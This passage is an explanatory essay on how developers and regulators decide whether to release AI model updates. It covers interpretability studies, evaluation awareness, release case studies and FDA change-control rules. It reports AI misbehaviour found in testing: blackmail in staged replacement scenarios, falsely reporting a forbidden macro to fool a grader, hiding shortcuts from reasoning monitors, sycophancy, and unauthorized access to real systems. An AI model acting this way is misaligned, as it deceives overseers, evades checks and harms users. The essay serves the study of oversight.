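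Experts can also trust explanations too much. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts worked with a model that was right about 70% of the time. Those who saw which concepts the model had recognized before giving its answer agreed with it 81% of the time. Other experts, who could correct the concepts and see the answer change, at first agreed with it 66% of the time. An agreement rate close to the model's accuracy doesn't prove good judgment, since someone could agree in the wrong cases, but the experts who could make corrections were also more accurate.

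### Charts that look convincing

Even people who build models for a living can be misled. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a dataset, a model trained on it, and one of two popular explanation tools. The model used 1994 census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. The exercise contained six problems that are common in such work. For example, the researchers had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. Only four participants expressed any doubt about the jump. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense".

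On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems. They rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw scrambled charts, in which the least important facts appeared to be the most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they did not rate it significantly less ready for deployment. About two thirds of all respondents leaned toward deployment. For each type of chart, fewer than 6% could accurately explain what the score on its axis meant.

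Respondents who were more confident that they understood the charts tended to read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49), and those with more experience were more reluctant to deploy. Training reviewers would probably help, but a reviewer can read a chart correctly and still not know whether the update is safe.

Studies of explanations need a placebo for comparison, such as scrambled charts. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) asked people to use explanations to pick the more accurate of two models. People who saw random explanations were right 54.8% of the time, so an explanation method should have to beat that figure, not just the 50% expected from guessing.

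### Faults that nobody has named

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, came closer to an approval decision. They asked 200 people whether they would recommend deploying a model that identified dog breeds, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some of the models relied on a spurious signal, meaning something in the image that has no real connection to the answer. In the researchers' medical examples, a hospital's tag on an X-ray told the model that the patient was a young child. Half the conditions included a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings:

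| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Highlighted parts of the image | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the rating of faulty models from 4 to 3. That helps somewhat, but a neutral rating wouldn't stop a release. With a warning, only people who saw how much each named concept mattered to the model rejected the faulty one, and that method works only if someone has already named the right concept. In two of the four groups, the warning also made people more doubtful about the sound model. The highlighting methods also raised false alarms, often marking the tag on X-rays even when the model ignored it.

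To confirm which models were faulty, the researchers added the signal to other images and counted how often the prediction changed to match it. It did so more than 85% of the time in faulty models and less than 10% of the time in sound ones. This test is purely behavioral, so anyone who suspected the signal could run it without an explanation of the model. Someone who had never thought of the signal would probably miss the fault with either behavioral evidence or explanations.

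*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers more encouraging evidence about unknown signals. It scores an explanation method by comparing the method's output for faulty and sound models, and suggests that some methods may reveal the difference. Both results could be right, because a computer can measure differences that a person looking at a few examples would overlook.

### Interpretability illusions

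Reviewers can also misread internal evidence that seems clear. An interpretability illusion is a convincing but wrong account of what part of a model represents or does. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found one in an early Google language model. They tried to interpret single units by reading the ten sentences that activated each unit most strongly. Unit 221 seemed to respond to the meaning of songs when the sentences were questions from the website Quora, to dated historical events when they came from Wikipedia, and to people taking things out of bags and pockets when they came from novels, although the model was the same each time.

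Across four collections of text, each unit had 2.5 different patterns on average. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences chosen by a unit, compared with 14% of sets chosen at random. But they also found one in 82% of the sets chosen by a random direction in the activations. The researchers attribute this partly to BERT giving similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to have something in common. Each collection also covers only a narrow slice of language. The researchers advise testing an interpretation on several collections.

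SAE directions are chosen more carefully, but their feature labels have a similar weakness. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explains that labels are usually scored by the correlation between a feature's actual activity and the activity a language model predicts from the label. This score measures how well a label describes *when* the feature is active, not whether the feature affects the model's replies. *DECODE* (2026) presents a visual tool that lets people check such automatic interpretations. That may catch some bad labels, but human annotators also found patterns in random directions.

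The natural remedy is to intervene on the feature and see what happens, but Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that interventions can mislead as well. Suppose analysts record a component's activations *a* on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and *b* on "The Colosseum is in". They then copy only the part of *a* that lies along a direction *v* of length 1:

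*b*′ = *b* + (*v* · *a* − *v* · *b*)*v*

If the model now answers "Paris" for the Colosseum, *v* seems to carry the landmark's location. A component with only two numbers is enough to show how this can go wrong. Let the first number differ between the landmarks, but suppose that later layers ignore it. Let the second be capable of changing the answer to "Paris", but suppose that it is 0 for both landmarks. Then *a* = (1, 0) and *b* = (−1, 0). If the analysts choose *v* = (1, 1)/√2, the formula gives

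*b*′ = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number has become 1, so the model answers "Paris", but it never uses this route in normal operation. If the analysts copied all of *a*, they would get (1, 0), and the answer would still be "Rome".

Makelov and colleagues found such directions in real language models, including in a layer that earlier work had judged almost irrelevant to the task. They think the same effect may explain why researchers can insert a fact by editing a layer that does not seem to store it. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even sensible explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their method. The two groups disagree about how common the problem is and what to call it.

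An accurate internal reading can create false assurance too. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes a model whose activations distinguished hazardous medical cases from harmless ones almost perfectly. A probe ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time. A reviewer who saw only that figure might conclude that the model handles hazards well, but its answers missed 79 of 144. Steering corrected 19 of the 79 and spoiled 4 of the 65 that the model had caught. (The 53-point gap that Konrad and colleagues cite appears to be 98.2% minus the 45% of hazards that the model caught. Those figures measure different things, so the exact size of the gap means little.)

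Barez and colleagues recommend that analysts always say how much of a model they examined. Saying that no deception circuit was found among the most influential tenth of components is a much weaker claim than saying that none exists. They also describe networks trained on a kind of abstract arithmetic. Researchers published one explanation of these networks in 2023 and a rival in 2024, and in 2025 researchers found both incomplete and published a broader account. This was careful work on small networks, so a reviewer should probably not be 99% sure of an explanation that analysts produced for a large chatbot in the week before its release.

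### Averages and fluent summaries

Behavioral evidence can mislead reviewers in similar ways. One of Kaur and colleagues' respondents was ready to deploy the model because its performance numbers seemed good. Suppose the curt chatbot gives wrong answers to 10% of customers. The polite version gives wrong answers to only 9% of most customers, but to 30% of sad customers, who make up 3% of the total. Its overall error rate is 0.97 × 9% + 0.03 × 30%, or about 9.6%. The average has improved although sad customers now get three times as many wrong answers. Someone reading the conversations might notice the problem, as OpenAI's testers did when they felt GPT-4o was slightly off despite its good scores.

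An approver can't read thousands of conversations and will usually rely on a summary, often written by an AI. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied how well people check fluent AI writing. Each of 800 participants saw a picture, a short scenario and an AI's moral judgment with its reasoning. Participants reported errors in 69% of the explanations that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with invented details, but only 39% of those that left out an important step. They reported errors in about 16% of the sound explanations.

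People's trust in the AI depended mostly on whether they agreed with its judgment. Confident wording cut the odds that they would report an error by roughly 40%, but barely changed how much they said they trusted the AI. The researchers chose moral questions because readers cannot easily look up the right answers. People might therefore do better with a summary of test results, which they could compare with the transcripts. But a summary has to leave things out, and readers were worst at noticing omissions. AI checkers also had more trouble with omissions than with other errors.

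Asking another AI whether a summary is clear may not solve this. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026), 15 people scored a model's replies using written descriptions of what the model had learned to aim for. Across 400 judgments, their scores correlated at only about 0.5 with those of an AI given a similar task.

No published experiment seems to have measured whether reviewers who see both behavioral and internal evidence about a model update are justified in their confidence. Some teams in auditing games had both kinds of evidence, but nobody assigned it at random. A developer could give groups of reviewers the same mix of faulty and clean updates, with behavioral evidence, internal evidence or both, and compare the groups' Brier scores. Without such a test, it is unclear whether adding a second kind of evidence makes reviewers more accurate or only more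 confident.

### Combining two clean results

If reviewers know how often each check makes mistakes, they can calculate how confident to be. The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose 5% of updates are bad, and behavioral tests pass 40% of bad updates and 95% of good ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an update is bad after it passes is

(0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 2.2%

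Now suppose an internal check clears 50% of bad updates and 80% of good ones. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, the chance that an update is bad after both results come back clean is

(0.05 × 0.40 × 0.50) / (0.05 × 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.80) ≈ 1.4%

Of 10,000 updates, 500 are bad, and 200 of those pass the tests. The internal check catches 100 of the 200, but it also flags 1,805 good updates that passed the tests.

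This calculation fails if both checks miss the same bad updates. Suppose the internal check still clears 250 of the 500 bad updates, but these include all 200 that passed the tests. Among updates that passed the tests, the internal check then removes only good ones. An update that passes both checks has a 2.7% chance of being bad, which is higher than the 2.2% after the tests alone and about twice what the reviewer believes.

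| Behavioral tests | Internal check | Chance the update is bad, independent mistakes | Chance the update is bad, same updates missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Clear | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Pass | Alarm | 5.2% | 0% |
| Fail | Clear | 28% | 12% |
| Fail | Alarm | 61% | 72% |

The table also shows how much weight to give each check when they disagree. If the two checks make mistakes independently, an update that passes the tests but sets off the internal alarm is still about 95% likely to be good. The alarm might justify a few more days of testing, but it is weak grounds for abandoning the update. An update that fails the tests but passes the internal check is much more likely to be bad, and the internal result offers little reassurance. These conclusions depend on the made-up error rates, and a more accurate internal check would deserve more weight.

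The tests and the internal check are likely to miss the same faults if the analysts examine only the testers' messages, so the reviewer needs to know how often the internal check clears bad updates *that have already passed the tests*. In this example, passing the internal check is reassuring only if that rate is below 80%, the rate at which the check clears good updates. The retailer's developer could estimate the rate for bad updates by planting many different faults, keeping the faulty copies that pass every behavioral test, and measuring what share of them the analysts clear. The estimate would depend on which faults the developer thought to plant.

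## How AI companies have decided on real updates

AI companies rarely publish how often their reviews approve bad updates or hold back good ones. They do describe individual decisions, usually in a document released with a new model or in an explanation after something goes wrong. In the best-documented cases, companies decided whether to release an update based on behavioral evidence. Reviewers used white-box evidence mostly to judge whether they could believe the behavioral tests.

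### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but its test scores were good and trial users rated it well. The users' approval led OpenAI to release it. OpenAI later explained that none of its release tests measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, although some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Staff also tested for invented facts and deception, but mainly to track progress, so a bad result would not necessarily have stopped the release.

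The user trial had a more basic weakness, because OpenAI judged the model partly by the same kind of feedback it had used in training. One of the changes in the update rewarded the model for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would then do well when trial users rated it with a thumbs-up. The polite chatbot's developer would make the same mistake by training it on customers' courtesy ratings and then asking customers to rate its courtesy.

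After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when it could measure them only roughly and user trials looked good. It added tests for sycophancy and planned an early trial phase for volunteers. It also said it would give more weight to what staff notice when they talk with the model, and would announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

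These changes all concern behavioral evidence. That seems reasonable, since OpenAI already had a warning and chose to discount it. It might also have discounted an unexplained feature in the activations, which would have been another vague worry weighed against good numbers. But the new policy may also hold back good updates. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine, and without that figure nobody can tell how much their unease should count.

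### Making a model less suspicious

Better tests help only if the model behaves in them as it does in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that it is being tested, and Anthropic had to address it before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In one of the company's staged scenarios, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, and testers watch whether it blackmails him. Sonnet 4.5 did not, but it often said that the situation looked like a test. It may have refrained because it was unwilling to blackmail anyone, or only because it recognized the test.

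Steering offers a way to separate these explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the version that Anthropic later used on Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers record the model's activations on a prompt that says it is undergoing testing and on a matched prompt that does not, then subtract one from the other:

*v* = *a*(test) − *a*(control)

Subtracting a multiple of *v* while the model runs should make it less inclined to treat the situation as a test. According to Nanda, Engels and colleagues, when Anthropic's researchers steered Sonnet 4.5 in roughly this way, it mostly stopped mentioning testing, and its rate of blackmail rose from zero to 8%. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar experiment on a blackmail scenario. Removing 28 directions linked to evaluation awareness cut how often the model said it recognized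 the test from 71% to 3%, and it resorted to blackmail in 13 of 180 attempts, up from none.

The original score of zero therefore made the model look somewhat better than it was, but the model still behaved well most of the time when it no longer seemed suspicious. The exact rates are less reliable, because steering may weaken a general wariness along with the suspicion of being tested, and because no customer will ever use the steered model. Even so, in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 first among the case studies that had influenced his thinking about the field.

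### Turning activations into sentences

Steering changes a model's behavior but doesn't identify which transcripts a reviewer should worry about. For the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also had natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which translate activations into English. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) contrasts them with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), whose output someone still has to interpret.

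An NLA consists of two language models, both of which begin as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation *h* in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor reads only that description and tries to reproduce the original numbers. Its attempt is *ĥ*, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the pair to make the squared error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² as small as possible on average. The description must therefore contain information about the activation, and nobody has to supply a correct description to learn from. The researchers scored the result by

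1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so between a fifth and two fifths of the variation never made it through the text.

This training does not reward descriptions for being readable or true. The researchers first trained both models on ordinary summaries of text, which kept the descriptions in recognizable English. They then checked whether the models were using a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words apparently carried most of the information.

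A bigger problem was that the descriptions made false claims about the model's input at a substantial rate, which further training did not reduce. They were more reliable about themes than details. For example, an NLA might correctly identify a text's subject as Korean historical records but name a source that the text never mentions. Claims that recurred across neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. But these checks cover only claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the text. There is no comparable text for checking a claim about what the model believes.

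### What the readings added before release

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA descriptions suggested that the model had settled on Russian as the user's first language even before the message mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples but left the replies in the original language, and they later found training data that matched this guess.

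Automated tests also showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the output of its tools. In one case, the testers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. A reviewer could read this as a harmless correction or as a willingness to misreport results. The NLA's output suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. The output referred to deception only as the model wrote the number, so the researchers thought the model had noticed the discrepancy, not planned to deceive. A separate analysis of which features influenced the answer supported the view that 491 came from the model's earlier calculation.

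In both cases, people had already seen the faulty behavior, and the internal readings suggested a cause. The same is partly true of a case from the later audit of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros (small reusable pieces of code), but it used one and set a variable to indicate that it had not. Anyone who read the script could catch the false statement. The NLA descriptions also suggested a motive, because they presented the variable as a trick to mislead a grader. Such a motive should worry a reviewer more than a careless error would.

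Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that the model never put into words. They took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and marked the response as showing awareness if the NLA's description of any of them referred to a test. They marked more than 5% of the responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model had never mentioned being tested. On some coding problems, the descriptions named the benchmark.

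A rule that marks a response when only one of 50 tokens looks suspicious is sensitive to small errors. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors were independent, the rule would mark 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%, of responses. The researchers estimated the background rate from 50 coding sessions by Anthropic staff. The rule marked two of them, both conversations about designing evaluations. With so few sessions, the true background rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a result only slightly above 5% on a single evaluation is weak evidence of a rate above background.

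The overall pattern is more convincing. Steering the model toward evaluation awareness raised the NLA measure on all six evaluations where researchers tried it, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons, because they have not shown that a reading of 20% corresponds to any particular degree of belief. On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model wrote that it was being tested, probably because the measure samples only 50 tokens of a very long response.

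They also had an investigator agent use NLAs to audit the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit errors in reward models. With only the NLA and the ability to chat with the model, the agent could identify the root cause, which earlier agents had not reliably managed without the training data. In a typical successful run, it first got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then used the NLA to connect this habit to reward models. Adding SAEs did not reliably help. When the agent could only search the documents that had planted the objective, adding NLAs made no improvement because searching worked well by itself. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviors that the agent found.

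The result depended on which layer the NLA was trained on, and explanations from one trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. The researchers had also changed an earlier grading rule to give credit for evidence from internals, which was reasonable but helped their own method. The behavior was planted, and NLAs had not helped with the unplanned faults that Karvonen and colleagues studied. For a release review, NLAs seem most useful for suggesting explanations that someone can test.

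### The 43% figure for Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.2 for approved organizations. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Before the release, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5.2's automated tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 1 meant the tools' readings showed no sign of awareness. Scores from 2 to 5 meant the evidence was weak or the awareness had no connection to anything the model did. A score of 6 or higher meant the readings linked the awareness to a specific choice.

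Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the pseudonymous critic cheema (2026) credits the company with trying to measure evaluation awareness, but objects that it gave little or no estimate of how much better or worse that awareness had made the model behave.

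That omission makes the test results hard to interpret, because the same 43% could call for a trivial correction or for stopping the release. Suppose, for illustration, that the model misbehaves in 1% of all test conversations and never in the 43% where awareness of being tested shaped a choice. If it would otherwise have misbehaved in those conversations as often as in the rest, the rate without awareness would be 1% / 0.57, or about 1.8%. But the most tempting scenarios may also be the easiest to recognize as tests. If the model would have misbehaved in half of the 43%, the rate would be 22.5%. The rate could also be below 1%, if the model sometimes misbehaves because it thinks a test has no real consequences.

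A simple behavioral experiment can estimate how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior, without examining activations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into taking an illegitimate shortcut. The model took a shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

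This evidence is tentative. The research took a couple of days, and peralice chose the added line because it had seemed especially revealing in earlier work. The experiment also shows how the model reacts to being told about a test, whereas auditors usually worry about a model that realizes on its own that it is being tested. If Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in some of the attempts without the added line, 34% may understate how often it would take shortcuts in ordinary work.

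In other tempting tasks, Fable 5.2 almost never appeared to cheat. When peralice first skimmed the exceptions, the model's explanations were so plausible that the graders seemed to have made a mistake. On closer reading, the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. It also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task that happened to have exploitable flaws. A reviewer who tested it only with obvious traps would have overrated it.

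Other models may react differently. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models working as agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was measuring changed its success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects. The gaps between tests and real use were largest for the models that most often stated wrong guesses about the test's purpose.

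The two findings may be consistent, since peralice's added line also told the model that the benchmark measured agent behavior. The difference may just as well come from the models. Either way, an approver can't assume that a model always behaves better when it suspects a test, and can't tell from a count of transcripts that show such suspicion alone whether to adjust the results up or down.

Another option is to test the new model on conversations that do not look like tests. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI took about 1.3 million conversations from real use, removed the old model's replies and had the candidate model write new ones. OpenAI used these to predict how often each kind of misbehavior would occur after release. Half of the predictions were within a factor of 1.5, but the worst were off by a factor of about ten. GPT-5.2 classified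 5.1% of the simulated conversations as evaluations, almost the same as the 5.4% for real ones. The method would miss misbehavior that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. The retailer's developer could do the same with last month's customer messages, and would probably learn more than from another set of invented complaints.

### A penalty that taught a model to say less

Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and reviewers read it for signs of cheating. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) gives an example of how training can spoil this evidence. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

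Google explained that the drop in admitted shortcuts did not mean the model was taking fewer of them, and it cited the case as a reason not to penalize what models write in their reasoning. A reviewer who counted only admitted shortcuts would have concluded that the update had made the model much more honest. A reviewer can ask whether any part of the training rewarded or punished the reasoning, and trust clean reasoning less if it did. Answering that requires the training records, because neither the model's replies nor its activations can replace them.

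Anthropic, like Google, has had this kind of accident or exposure. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews AI companies' safety documents, lists grading pressure on written reasoning among the disclosures in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

Written reasoning may also reveal less without any such penalty, and Lindsey gives two recent examples. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

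### The model OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its users and developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within its authorized tasks.

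All the reasons that became public for holding the release were behavioral. The decision is also consistent with OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o rollback to let deception and other bad conduct block a launch. It is a counterexample to the idea that a company will always find a reason to release a model, though one case is not enough to tell how strict the standard is.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Better test results for a replacement would not by themselves show that the fault was gone, as with the polite chatbot's forbidden refunds.

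### Faults that reviewers knew about

Alarming behavior does not always stop a release. Anthropic gave some customers limited access to Claude Mythos Preview after seeing the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. In rare cases, earlier versions had tried to hide what they were doing. Anthropic judged that this tendency was undesirable but did not significantly raise the risk of seriously harmful actions.

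That summer, Claude models running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. A misconfigured test environment had connected the models to the internet. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access, and Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The company had already described both alignment problems in documents it published with earlier models.

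Behavioral testing had thus found the right faults, but the reviewers had misjudged what those faults could lead to. A description of the responsible circuits might not have corrected that judgment, because the reviewers also needed to imagine a test environment with a faulty connection to the internet, which is a fact about the model's surroundings rather than the model itself.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. Anthropic still released the models.

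### The argument in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the reasoning behind the "low" rating as eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, meaning abilities to undermine the company's oversight on purpose. Another is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic gives four grounds for it:

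- experience with earlier Anthropic models
- experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned
- the particular training that these models received
- the results of the company's alignment assessment

Anthropic evidently gives internal evidence a supporting role in its argument. This evidence does not have its own claim and matters mainly within the alignment assessment, where it can help show whether a model behaved well only because it recognized a test. The rest of the argument concerns training, past conduct, the limits of the models' abilities and the chance that monitors would catch a harmful action, so someone could reject all the internal evidence without rejecting most of the argument.

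These grounds for confidence are less independent than they appear. Earlier models are reassuring largely because nobody saw severe misalignment in them, which is good evidence only if they could not hide it. The alignment assessment relies on much the same assumption. If that assumption is wrong, several of the grounds fail together, just as two checks give false comfort when they miss the same updates. Anthropic acknowledges among the report's limitations that covert abilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believes.

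METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

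Their reasoning supports releasing the current models but offers little help with the next ones. If a model is safe because its abilities are limited, every update that makes it more capable weakens the case for its safety. That case must then rely more on evidence about what the model is trying to do, and METR did not find Anthropic's evidence on that point strong.

In December, Anthropic's Lindsey wrote that tools for translating internal activity into text were becoming the basis of the company's production monitors, but that the tools were not reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

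### What the accounts leave out

Anthropic acknowledges in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on evaluations someone built. Readers also need to know which scores would have changed the company's decision, and companies often do not say. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then relies on an overall impression to decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. He thinks most of these decisions are good, but he wanted to know how high the biology results would have had to be to trigger the next threshold.

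| Decision | Evidence described | What apparently decided it | What outsiders still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, released April 2025 | Test scores, user trial, expert testers | Trial users' approval | How often testers' doubts had been right before |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved September 2026 | Alignment tests | Failure to meet OpenAI's standards | A model they can test for themselves |
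| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released September 2026 | Tests, risk report, real incidents | Judgment that catastrophic risk was low | Some examples behind the risk report |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released November 2026 | Tests and white-box review of transcripts | Judgment that misalignment risk remained low | The effect of evaluation awareness on behavior |

METR's reviewers saw material that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its August report, and it led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

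Companies largely choose which decisions to explain, beyond what the law requires them to disclose. A harmful release usually becomes public because users notice the harm. But if a company quietly holds back a good update because of a misread feature or an oversensitive tester, outsiders may never hear of it. The public record can therefore show that reviewers have let bad updates through, but it contains almost no evidence of how many good ones they have stopped.

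## What existing approval rules ask for

AI companies mostly decide for themselves what evidence supports a release. Medical regulators and bank supervisors have had to specify the evidence they expect from others, and newer laws in Europe and California do the same for general-purpose AI models. These rules show what institutions have found workable, although workable rules can still miss serious faults. None of the four sets of rules requires analysis of a model's internals.

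### Approving medical updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must normally authorize a significant change to a medical device before the manufacturer can sell the changed version. Authorizing each change would be slow for AI software that the manufacturer retrains often. Since December 2022, a statute has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make any change described in the plan without a new application.

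In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The FDA's August 2025 version keeps this structure. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and compares each retrained model with both the original device and the latest version. If a model fails and the failure cannot be resolved, the manufacturer records the result and does not release the update. The guidance is not binding, but departing from an authorized plan can make it illegal to sell the device.

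One of the FDA's invented examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms, without losing more than a set amount of sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it detects). Suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the plan allows a loss of 3 percentage points. If the retrained model detects 89% of *n* unstable patients in a test, an approximate lower limit on its true sensitivity is

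0.89 − 1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11 / *n*)

With 500 patients, the limit is 86.3%, below the required 87%, so the update fails. With 1,000 patients, it is 87.1%, and the update passes if false alarms have also fallen enough. Such a rule prevents a manufacturer from getting an update approved by testing it on too few people to reveal a problem.

In a variation on the example, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability, which the plan did not cover, so it needs a new authorization. This requirement works here because the manufacturer noticed the ability. A model that passed every planned test but had also learned something nobody noticed could be released under the existing plan.

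In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers which parts of the software they will retrain and why, but it does not ask them to analyze what the network learns as a result.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a lung disease, was updated under such a plan. The new version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. A similar rule could have caught the polite chatbot's errors with sad customers if someone had listed them as a subgroup.

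Most manufacturers don't yet use these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024. The approach suits software with a narrow purpose and a measurable result, but it is less clear how to apply it to a chatbot that answers any medical question. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for advice on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI, both before and after sale. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, calls the proposal "competency-based".

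### Theory and results in banking

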